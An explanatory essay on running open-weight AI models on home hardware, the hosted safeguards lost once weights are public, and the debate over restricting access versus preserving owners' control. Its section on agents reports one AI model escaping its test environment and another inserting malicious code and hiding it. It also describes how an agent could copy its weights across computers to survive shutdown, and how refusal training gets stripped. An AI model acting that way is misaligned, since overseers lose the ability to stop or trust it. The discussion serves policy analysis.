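# Local AI hardware and the case for restricting who can run capable models

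## How a model runs on a home machine, and what its developer can no longer do

Local AI, or local inference, means running a trained artificial intelligence model on a computer that the user controls. Most people instead use a website or app to reach a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. Local inference requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released them. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces much of the practice to March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran Meta's LLaMA models acceptably on ordinary processors and memory.

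Only the user oversees a model running on a home machine. Some people conclude that governments or companies should restrict access to capable models, or to the machines that run them. Others object that such restrictions would put a few firms and states in charge of AI. Much of the disagreement depends on how these models run, and on which protections stop working once a developer has published a model.

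A man who wants a program to encrypt the files on strangers' computers, so that he can demand money for the key, might first ask Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the safeguards he would face. Claude is trained to decline such requests. Separately, classifiers (versions of Claude adapted to detect particular violations) scan the conversation as it happens. If one flags an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, block it. Staff can later examine the account for a pattern of abuse, and warn its owner or close it. Other tools summarize many exchanges, which may expose a project that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces.

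In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of policy breach, including use from unsupported regions, so it doesn't measure how many people wanted malware. Attackers who try to get past hosted safeguards still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

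The man then puts the same request to an open-weight model on his desktop, using a copy whose refusal training somebody has already removed. The program loads a file, does the arithmetic and prints an answer. No classifier scans the prompt, because he has not installed one. He has no account to lose, and the computer need not be online. He did not have to modify the model himself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Whether the malware would work depends on how capable a model his machine can hold.

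| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy, unmodified | Downloaded copy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training inside the model | Acts | Acts | Gone or much weaker |
| Filters on requests and answers | Act, under the provider's control | Act only if the user installs them | Act only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring for patterns of abuse | Acts | None | None |
| Warnings and account bans | Act | None | None |
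| Correction or withdrawal of a faulty model | Provider can change it for everyone | User decides whether to update | User decides whether to update |

### What the developer gives up

OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or to optimise directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add mitigations or revoke access.

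*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It could publish a corrected version but could not make people who had already downloaded the model switch to it.

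The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. It cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a user, as Tse and colleagues note, and it cannot ensure that the output carries a watermark, because anyone who runs the model can remove the labelling. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, concedes that misuse of local models is hard to track and that direct evidence is limited, so writers often extrapolate from AI risks in general. A shortage of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence of whether misuse is rare or common.

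The developer's remaining control comes mostly before publication, when it decides which data to train on, how hard to attack its own model in testing, and whether to release it. Afterwards, it can monitor the modified versions that people post publicly, which helps somewhat, but it can't see private copies.

Hosted and local models differ less sharply than the malware example suggests. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues observe can override its guardrails. Conversely, a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. The safeguards around a model depend on who controls the machine it runs on, regardless of how its weights are licensed.

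### What is in the download

A downloaded model is mainly a large file of numbers. Each number, called a parameter or weight, sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, which calculates one token, appends it to the text and calculates the next.

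Training a model takes far more computing power than inference, or running it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training for leading models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Even gpt-oss-120b, a middling model by that standard, took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. Inference on the same model needs one H100. Once the model's file is public, someone who could never have trained it can therefore run it, and the developer's heavy spending on training does not prevent this.

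Safety fine-tuning, which happens late in training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same parameters as the rest of training, and further training can change them again. The durability of the safeguards depends on how easily this can be done. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" describes these models better than the popular label "open source".

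Two techniques make inference less demanding. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, much like rounding a figure to fewer decimal places, and this lowers quality somewhat. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of these groups for each token, so it runs faster than a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

The gpt-oss models use both. In each layer of gpt-oss-120b, a small router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token, so each step uses about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. The idle experts still take up memory because the router may pick any of them for the next token. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each, compared with the 16 bits common in unquantised models. The file is roughly 61 gibibytes and fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b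 runs on systems with as little as 16 GB.

### Three kinds of home machine

Memory size is the first limit on what a person can run. To produce each token, the machine must read the model's active parameters from memory, so the whole model has to sit somewhere the chip can reach quickly. A model that does not fit either fails to load or spills into slower storage and may become too slow to use. Once the model fits, memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a second the chip can read from memory, caps how fast it generates text. Lee and colleagues explain that in many local uses, moving the parameters takes longer than the arithmetic.

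Many enthusiasts already own a gaming graphics card. Its memory is very fast but limited, with at most a few tens of gigabytes on the largest cards, which suits models the size of gpt-oss-20b. Owners can run larger mixture-of-experts models because software can keep part of the model on the card and the rest in the computer's ordinary, cheaper memory, though the model then runs more slowly. Nvidia's cards appear to be the most widely used. Among the llama.cpp download files that name a type of hardware, the version for Nvidia's CUDA software accounts for 24.3% of downloads and the one for Apple's chips for 8.7%, though Lee and colleagues treat such counts as an imperfect proxy for use.

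In some newer desktops, such as Apple's Mac Studio, Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. Tom's Hardware's *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo* presents the Halo, a mini PC, as AMD's answer to the DGX Spark. The Halo has 128 GB of memory, and AMD (2026) claims that it runs models of up to 200 billion parameters. A model that large would have to be quantised, since 128 GB leaves room for only about five bits per parameter.

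AMD scheduled the next Halo for the second half of 2026 and raised the figures to 192 GB of shared memory and 300 billion parameters. The graphics processor can use up to 160 GB of that memory, according to StorageReview. One commentator in GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform* called the processor and graphics changes a small step and memory the most important specification. Shared memory is generally slower than the memory on a good graphics card, so these desktops can hold larger models but generate text more slowly for the same amount of data read from memory.

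A multi-GPU workstation is a large computer with two or more graphics cards, and the software divides the model among them. Four 32 GB cards can together hold about as much as a Halo and read it much faster. The drawbacks are the price, the electricity use, the heat and the need for some skill to set it up.

The largest open-weight models strain all of these machines. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early 2025, needs several servers in its full form, according to Sokhansanj, although heavily quantised versions have run on high-end consumer hardware. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in the best hosted model and its appearance in another kind of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The lag may be different for the smaller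 models that fit on a home machine.

### Where access can be restricted

A restriction could apply at four points between a model's developer and a desktop: the release of the weights, the hubs and companies that distribute or host them, data-centre chips, and consumer devices.

A restriction on release applies before the weights become public. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones of risk, with full release for green, staged or restricted release for yellow, and suspension for red. Their example of staged release is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then offered wider access through its own servers, and finally released the full weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes deferring any release that cannot be made safe. A common test for such decisions is marginal risk, the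 harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, though a series of small additions can add up.

Model hubs such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model or refuse to host versions modified for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to casual malicious users but a poor one against motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere. The core team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the company now influences both where many users find models and how they run them. Cloud companies that host open-weight models can also filter requests and check who their customers are.

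A government can control who buys the most powerful data-centre chips, or require large buyers to report what they do with them. These limits affect training and large-scale hosting. Sokhansanj identifies a practical advantage, which is that regulators can see data centres because they need heavy investment and a physical site. The limits don't apply to home hardware such as a gaming card or a Mac Studio.

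The strictest form of restriction on consumer devices is locked-down hardware, which runs only software approved by its maker or a regulator. A milder form might use remote attestation, in which a device sends cryptographic proof of which software it is running, and a service or an authority uses that proof to decide what to allow.

These are separate policies with separate supporters, and an argument for one does not justify the others. Tse and colleagues, who would suspend the release of a model that crossed their red lines, also count private, offline use on people's own devices among the benefits of open weights. Someone else might want tight limits on chip sales and no limits on publication. Once someone has a working copy on their disk, controls on release, hubs and data-centre chips cannot stop that person from running it. Only a restriction on the device could, and it would also affect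 everyone who bought the same machine for something else.

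## The case for restricting who can run capable models

Most AI policy assumes, often without stating it, that models run in data centres where regulators can find them, as Sokhansanj observes. People who want to restrict access argue that this assumption is failing while the models become more dangerous. Their argument has five steps:

1. Someone who controls the machine can remove a model's safeguards.
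2. Nobody else can see what that person does with the model.
3. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.
4. The models that private individuals can run will eventually be capable enough for a few people to cause mass harm with them.
5. Governments or developers must therefore limit access before models reach that level.

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post for people who work on policy, applies this reasoning to biological weapons. Someone who asks a local model how to grow a virus leaves no record with a provider. They can also train the model further on virology papers, which could make it more useful for an attack than the version its developer tested. A local model hides only one stage of a plot, which may still be discovered through purchases, accomplices or messages.

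Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released, so supporters of restriction want to act before there is proof of harm. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper warns that open-weight models can spread "rapidly and permanently" and mentions about 7,000 on Hugging Face whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

The claim about future capability matters most and is the hardest to check, because it is a forecast. It also concerns the models that individuals can run, which are weaker than the best hosted ones. Even if the forecast is right, limiting access is justified only if it keeps models away from people who would misuse them and prevents harm that outweighs what everyone else loses. Somebody must also recognise the dangerous level of capability before a developer publishes a model that reaches it.

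### A few misusers among millions

An example with hypothetical figures shows why supporters worry about a handful of people. Suppose that 10 million people run a capable model at home and that one in a million of them wants to kill a large number of people. Each of these 10 people makes one attempt. Without the model, an attempt has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. If the model raises the chance to 10%, the expected number becomes 1. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to about 65%.

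As a formula, the harm that the model adds is:

extra successes = users × malicious share × (chance with the model − chance without it)

The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Attempts | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Extra expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ten times as many users | 100 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| One user in 100 million is malicious | 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 0.009 |
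| The model helps only slightly | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| Attackers already have good help elsewhere | 10 | 8% | 10% | 0.2 |

The inputs multiply, so a tenfold error in the number of users or the malicious share produces a tenfold error in the answer. Researchers can approximate the number of users, but the malicious share is much harder to estimate because mass attacks are rare and people who abandon plans for one leave few records. The model's effect on an attacker's chances is equally uncertain. Only the marginal risk counts, so a capable model adds little if attackers could already get similar help from a textbook or a search engine.

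The severity of each success matters just as much. The original example would add nine expected deaths if each success killed ten people, and 900,000 if each killed a million. Supporters of restriction therefore write more about pandemics than about fraud, even though fraud is far more common.

By the same arithmetic, a rule that takes the model away from 9 million harmless users while all ten attackers still find a copy leaves the expected number of successes at 1. If the rule instead stops nine of the ten attackers from getting the model, and each of them falls back to a 1% chance, the number drops to 0.19. If it stops only two, the number is 0.82. Supporters can reply that people who need a model's help are probably less skilled than those who don't, and so easier to stop, although finding a file on the internet takes far less skill than growing a virus.

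The example also leaves out what the other users do. Some of them may use the same model to repair software or detect an outbreak, which would lower every attacker's chance of success.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

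One of his examples is "easy nukes". A real nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, materials that are hard to produce and that governments can guard. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Even if almost everyone refrained, a few people out of billions would want to destroy a city, out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money. He calls this group the "apocalyptic residual", and it plays the same part in his argument as the ten attackers in the calculation above.

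Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that most people strongly condemn, no body can solve serious problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. He doubts that halting technology or changing people's motives would work as a general solution, so he looks mainly at much stronger policing and global governance. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers screen the recordings for signs of an attack. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such powers could also serve a tyrant.

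People who apply the argument to AI treat a sufficiently capable open-weight model as a possible black ball. The comparison is imperfect, since a model supplies instructions and advice, and an attacker would still need pathogens or equipment that governments can guard separately. But it helps explain why policy proposals concentrate on training and release. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The uranium comparison fits training a leading model fairly well, but running a finished one at home is closer to Bostrom's glass and metal, because ordinary people already have the materials.

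### An agent with no single off switch

Another argument for restriction applies even when no user is malicious. An AI agent combines a model, which chooses each action, with a program that carries it out, for example by running a command or sending a message, and returns the result to the model. If the model is hosted, every step requires a response from the provider's servers, so the provider can stop a misbehaving agent by refusing to respond, wherever the program is running.

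An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to depend on any one company's servers. If it copied its program and the model's weights to other computers, either by renting them or by breaking in, each copy could keep running after the others were switched off. To stop the agent, the authorities would have to find every copy, on computers belonging to many owners in several countries.

Recent incidents support part of this argument. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. Closed models have misbehaved too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then to hide what it had done.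 These cases are evidence that agents can cross the boundaries people set for them, but MacCarthy describes no case of an agent keeping copies of itself running on strangers' computers.

An agent that spreads between computers is limited by its size. A traditional computer worm is small enough to run on almost any machine, but gpt-oss-120b, at about 61 gibibytes, is not. A smaller model would fit on more computers but might be worse at breaking into them. The shutdown argument becomes stronger as home machines gain memory and small models improve. A spreading agent must also use the network, so owners and internet companies have a chance to notice it, which they don't have when a person uses a model offline.

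Runaway agents also require different controls from misuse. Checking customers' identities might stop a would-be poisoner, but it does nothing about an agent whose owner meant no harm. To be able to shut such agents down, somebody would have to keep the model's weights private or retain some control over the machines that can run it.

### Who makes the argument, and what they would restrict

Sokhansanj accepts much of the case for restriction. He describes local models as invisible to regulators and stripped of safety constraints, and says their capabilities lag only months behind the best proprietary systems. Yet he does not propose limiting who may run them, because he also values the privacy and independence they offer. He would instead track where AI-generated content comes from, develop "configurable safe computing environments", and involve open-source developers in oversight. He would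 also give people who act responsibly some protection from liability. The computing environments would affect the user's device, but he presents them as configurable, which is very different from a lock the owner cannot change.

Others who share his worries also do not propose a ban. Casper asks for more durable safeguards, better testing and fuller reporting by developers, and says the benefits of open weights are hard to overstate. The Counterfactual calls for research funding and a serious policy discussion about when developers should publish weights.

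MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants a mandatory safety review for both open and closed models, with a ban on those that fail. Writing in Tech Policy Press in August 2026, he objected that the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excluded open-weight models. He opposes a general ban on open models, which he calls a terrible idea.

MacCarthy would enforce the ban through hubs such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies that rent out servers. One objection is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. He compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and says that governments restrict guns and pirated material anyway, with real benefits. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies and users would be less likely to want it.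 He relies on international cooperation, especially with China, to deal with copies held abroad.

This is a reasonable case for reducing casual use, but it is weaker against the determined attackers who matter most in the calculation above. MacCarthy writes that these attackers would have to get the weights from a platform or run the model on a cloud company's servers. This leaves out copies people share with each other and models small enough to run at home.

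His review would also have to test what a model can do after someone has altered it. A model that refuses dangerous requests in its original form could pass, and somebody could then remove the refusals. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their output, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true, but the review would still certify a version that attackers don't have to use. Casper more usefully suggests giving testers access to the parameters, so that they can tamper with a model before its release and see what it can then do.

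Aguirre's main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities and that he believes nobody could control. He proposes a hard limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations on the total computing that goes into any model's output, and a separate limit of 10^20 operations a second on running a model. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the running limit equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed.

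Aguirre would back the limits with features built into advanced chips. To address the shutdown problem, one feature would make a chip get fresh permission at short intervals to keep running a model, so a regulator could switch the model off by withholding permission. He would also license powerful systems in tiers and prevent their release until developers had shown them to be safe.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects the burden to fall on a handful of large companies. But he concedes that faster hardware would make the limits apply to smaller and smaller clusters, "or even individual GPUs", and that better algorithms might require lower limits. The proposal exempts home machines because they are currently too slow to reach the limits, so that exemption could shrink.

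**Limiting clusters of chips.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Member governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and gather them in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could hold a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

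An ordinary home machine falls far below that ceiling, as does a single H100, which is enough to run gpt-oss-120b. The treaty would slow the arrival of more capable models, but its chip limit would not stop people from running the ones they already have.

**Licensing advanced models.** US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the announcement, in which Casar warns of both misuse and loss of control, with superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

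Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced systems. The department would also have to approve each system before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

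The bill's threshold would probably not cover some models that people can already download. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Even if the chips had run at full speed with 16-bit numbers, that would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A new training run of the same size would very likely exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's prohibition.

The ban on superintelligence could reach individuals. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that it covers acquiring and distributing such a system as well as building one, and that some violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also counts a system as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to match human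 abilities across a broad range of tasks. A developer might therefore have to consider how people could modify its model after downloading it. The bill remains in committee and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The table compares these proposals at the four points where a restriction could apply.

| Proposal | Release of weights | Hubs and cloud hosts | Data-centre chips | Consumer devices |
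|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | No ban | Shared oversight, no ban | No limit proposed | Optional safety tools |
| MacCarthy | Ban on models that fail a review | Would have to refuse banned models | No limit proposed | No limit proposed |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licences for powerful systems | Limits on running very large systems | Caps, enforced partly by the chips | None at first, possible later |
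| MIRI's draft treaty | Limits on training reduce what developers could release | Monitoring of large facilities | Tracking, and a ceiling on unmonitored clusters | Exempt below the ceiling |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Approval for advanced systems | Ban on distributing superintelligence | Export controls as part of foreign policy | No device limits announced, but a ban on acquiring superintelligence |

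None of these proposals includes limits on ordinary consumer devices. Aguirre comes closest, since he admits that his caps could one day cover a single graphics card. The Sanders-Casar bill could punish a person for acquiring a forbidden model, but its sponsors did not call for computers that block such models in their announcement.

The proposals therefore depend on acting early. If a developer published a model that could help a few people cause mass harm, supporters would have to accept the copies already on private disks or try to control the machines that run them. None of the proposals includes locked-down hardware, but its critics object that the same reasoning could lead to it after such a release.

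## The case against locked-down consumer hardware

Critics argue that locking home computers would weaken owners' control over their machines, concentrate power, hinder ordinary uses of local models, and possibly make everyone less safe.

### Who the computer obeys

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) imagines two requests to a legislature. The first is to ban hands-free phones from cars. Legislators may or may not agree, but everyone understands that a car without the phone is still a car. The second is to do something about wheels, because bank robbers use them to escape. That request fails because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

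Doctorow argues that a computer can run any program somebody writes for it, and that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those a government or company dislikes. He calls a locked device "a fully functional computer with spyware on it" because the company that sells it adds software that stops the owner from installing programs, seeing which ones are running or shutting them down.

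He draws this lesson from copyright. Film and music companies encrypted their files, then had to hide the keys from the people who owned the players, and then had to stop those people from telling others where the keys were. Sony put hidden software on 6 million audio CDs. The software blocked attempts to read the sound files and made the computer misreport what it was running.

In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, raised a related complaint about "trusted computing". This was a plan by Microsoft, Intel and media companies to build a cryptographic device into each computer and keep its keys secret from the owner. Stallman called it "treacherous computing". Programs would regularly download new rules, so a company or government could change what a computer allowed after someone had bought it.

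In a 2015 postscript, Stallman wrote that the chips built for remote attestation had failed to make it practical on PCs. By 2022 he thought a newer version had succeeded. He also pointed to Google's attestation service for Android phones, which already stops some banking apps from working on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. A rule on AI could work the same way, leaving people free to run an unapproved model but causing other services to reject their machines.

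Much of the argument carries over to AI. A graphics card runs a language model as a long series of multiplications, similar to those in a game or a weather simulation. A device could recognise a known model's file by its digital fingerprint, but quantising or fine-tuning the model changes that fingerprint. Software might infer from memory traffic that some language model is running, but not whether it is a forbidden one. A dependable lock would therefore have to refuse all software not on an approved list, including programs that owners write themselves, as one programmer did with the first version of llama.cpp.

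The copyright comparison is weaker in two places. First, any cheap player can play a copied song, but a large model needs a lot of fast memory. Manufacturers could therefore limit home AI without spyware by selling machines with less memory, although this would also hurt people who edit video. Second, Doctorow predicts that bans on particular programs will be "wholly ineffective" because copyright owners failed to stop copying. Someone who fears mass attacks would judge success differently, because even a rule that stops two attackers in ten helps.

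Freedom to compute has never covered every dangerous capability. Many countries make it a crime to break into other people's computers or to keep images of child sexual abuse on one's own. Some photocopiers and image editors, including Adobe Photoshop, block attempts to reproduce banknotes. Doctorow himself recalls the US telecoms regulator asking whether to require locked computers inside software-defined radios, because new software can turn a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter, and he admits that some future programs will alarm him.

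These precedents fall short of a general lock. The criminal laws punish people for what they do or possess, but don't restrict the machine. The banknote check only has to detect a fixed design, and a dangerous model has none. But a penalty after the fact is little use against somebody prepared to start a pandemic. If a home machine gave such a person a good chance of success, the owner's authority over it would be a poor reason to do nothing. Doctorow argues convincingly that a lock would take away owners' control over everything their computers do, but he does not show that no danger could justify that loss.

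### Power for the people inside

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of the machine-learning group fast.ai objects to the effects that successful restriction would have. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Many of the white paper's contributors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

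Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The only sure way to prevent misuse, in his view, is to keep the model private and let the public use a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full version, and their lead grows because they can study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, he argues, that lead could make a few companies stronger than any state.

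People without access would then try to get it. Howard estimated in 2023 that a large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million. Others could steal the weights or bribe someone to copy them. People who wanted power would seek jobs at the leading companies or on the licensing board that decided who could build the technology. The rules would mainly exclude law-abiding people who couldn't afford to train their own model.

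Howard expects this kind of regulation to reach home computers eventually. Gaming cards can train models as well as run them, and volunteers could link thousands of cards over the internet. He quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how to monitor AI chips, as saying that policing people's use of their personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that licensing cannot work without such policing. That follows only if scattered gaming cards can keep up with data centres, so a regulator who doubts they can may leave the cards unregulated.

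In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue more broadly that, historically, the people who control a technology have posed greater risks than the technology itself. Howard was still worried about a power imbalance in June 2026. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested that anyone who wants to slow AI down should ask the company with the top-ranked model not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. He criticised Anthropic for doing the opposite. He would prefer to spread the ability to improve AI as widely as possible.

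Two of Howard's claims are in some tension. He thinks companies cannot stop their weights from leaking, but also that they will gain enormous power by keeping them private. Both could happen if leaks reached rival firms and criminals but not ordinary users. But the more easily weights leak, the shorter any one company's monopoly will last.

Open weights may also spread less power than Howard hopes. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that open releases rarely give users a share of the profits or a say in how developers run their projects. Even with the most open models, research and development still depends on data centres. A person with gpt-oss-120b on a desktop can adapt it and keep using it after OpenAI changes its plans, but cannot train its successor. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* describes OpenAI's power as unaccountable and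 links it to Microsoft's monopoly, so a few firms could already dominate AI without any lock on home computers.

Governments could also counter concentration without giving everybody a private copy. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) describes "public AI", in which public bodies fund, provide and govern models that anyone can use, perhaps through a national agency or library-like organisations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) discusses shared governance of data, models or computing power by the communities that produce and depend on them. Either approach could limit a company's hold on AI, but people would have no way out if the public body or community governed badly. A working copy on a private machine gives them one, and although this is a modest power compared with training new models, a device lock would remove it.

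### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They compare two ways of dealing with misuse: non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain a capability, and resilience, which prepares society to suffer less damage from an attack and recover faster.

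Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which they argue is hard to enforce, concentrates control, and leaves society dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect everyone. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. Email filters and browsers have more information, because they can check where a message came from and where its links lead.

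Howard applies similar reasoning to biology. If someone could use a desktop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he would secure the printers, which he considers a far smaller job than restricting every computer. Doctorow also wants this sort of answer. In a summary reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, he asks for ways to reduce the harms of general-purpose computers "without recourse to spyware".

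Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten attackers, better screening by companies that sell DNA cuts each attacker's chance of success with the model from 10% to 2%. The expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.2, about the same as the 0.19 from keeping the model away from nine of the ten. Screening also works against attackers who never use AI, and it places no burden on the other 10 million people with a model at home.

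The 2% figure is invented, however, and real defences may arrive much more slowly. A new model can spread around the world in a day, while DNA suppliers in many countries might take years to adopt good screening. Resilience suits fraud and ordinary malware, where defenders can learn from many small failures, but it is less reassuring for a pandemic, in which the first failure could kill millions. Society can also pursue both policies, so the possibility of hardening laboratories is a good reason not to rely on access limits alone, but a weaker reason to reject them entirely.

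### Why people run models at home

A device lock would also affect people with no interest in weapons or AI policy. Lee, Howison and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running and customising local models, to learn what such people want from these models.

The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 that were relevant to their questions. From these, they selected heavily discussed posts and removed those about closed models, operating-system problems or particular consumer hardware. One researcher then labelled the themes by hand and discussed them with the team. The paper gives the final sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

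Control was a common motive for running models locally. One member complained that a provider's unannounced updates had broken their work, and another said a hosted model gave very different answers to the same prompt. A local model stays the same until its owner changes it. Members also wanted to keep sensitive code and personal data off companies' servers. One member, who used language models in therapy, ran them locally to protect patients' privacy.

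Cost also mattered, but local hardware was not always cheaper. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years before it became cheaper than paying for OpenAI's model. People who already own the hardware can experiment without paying a provider for each use.

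Many members disliked refusals, which they found patronising. They used "uncensored" models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. But the themes recorded by the researchers suggest that this was a fairly small part of the discussion:

| Theme | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| What openness means and how to protect it | 314 |
| Tinkering, mostly building tools | 284 |
| Cost | 144 |
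| Privacy | 129 |
| Role-play | 42 |

These numbers count labelled remarks, so they don't show how many people held each view. The sample over-represents lively arguments among enthusiasts, and it ends in January 2025, so the members' complaints about weak open models are out of date. It is good evidence that people have ordinary reasons to run models locally, but it can't show how common those reasons are among everyone who owns a capable computer.

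Members generally thought misuse posed little risk. They argued that bad actors would exist with or without open models, which overlooks how much a model might improve their chances. They also predicted that a ban would drive downloads from Hugging Face to less trustworthy sources, where files might carry malware. That is plausible, but their prediction is weak evidence because they want to keep their models.

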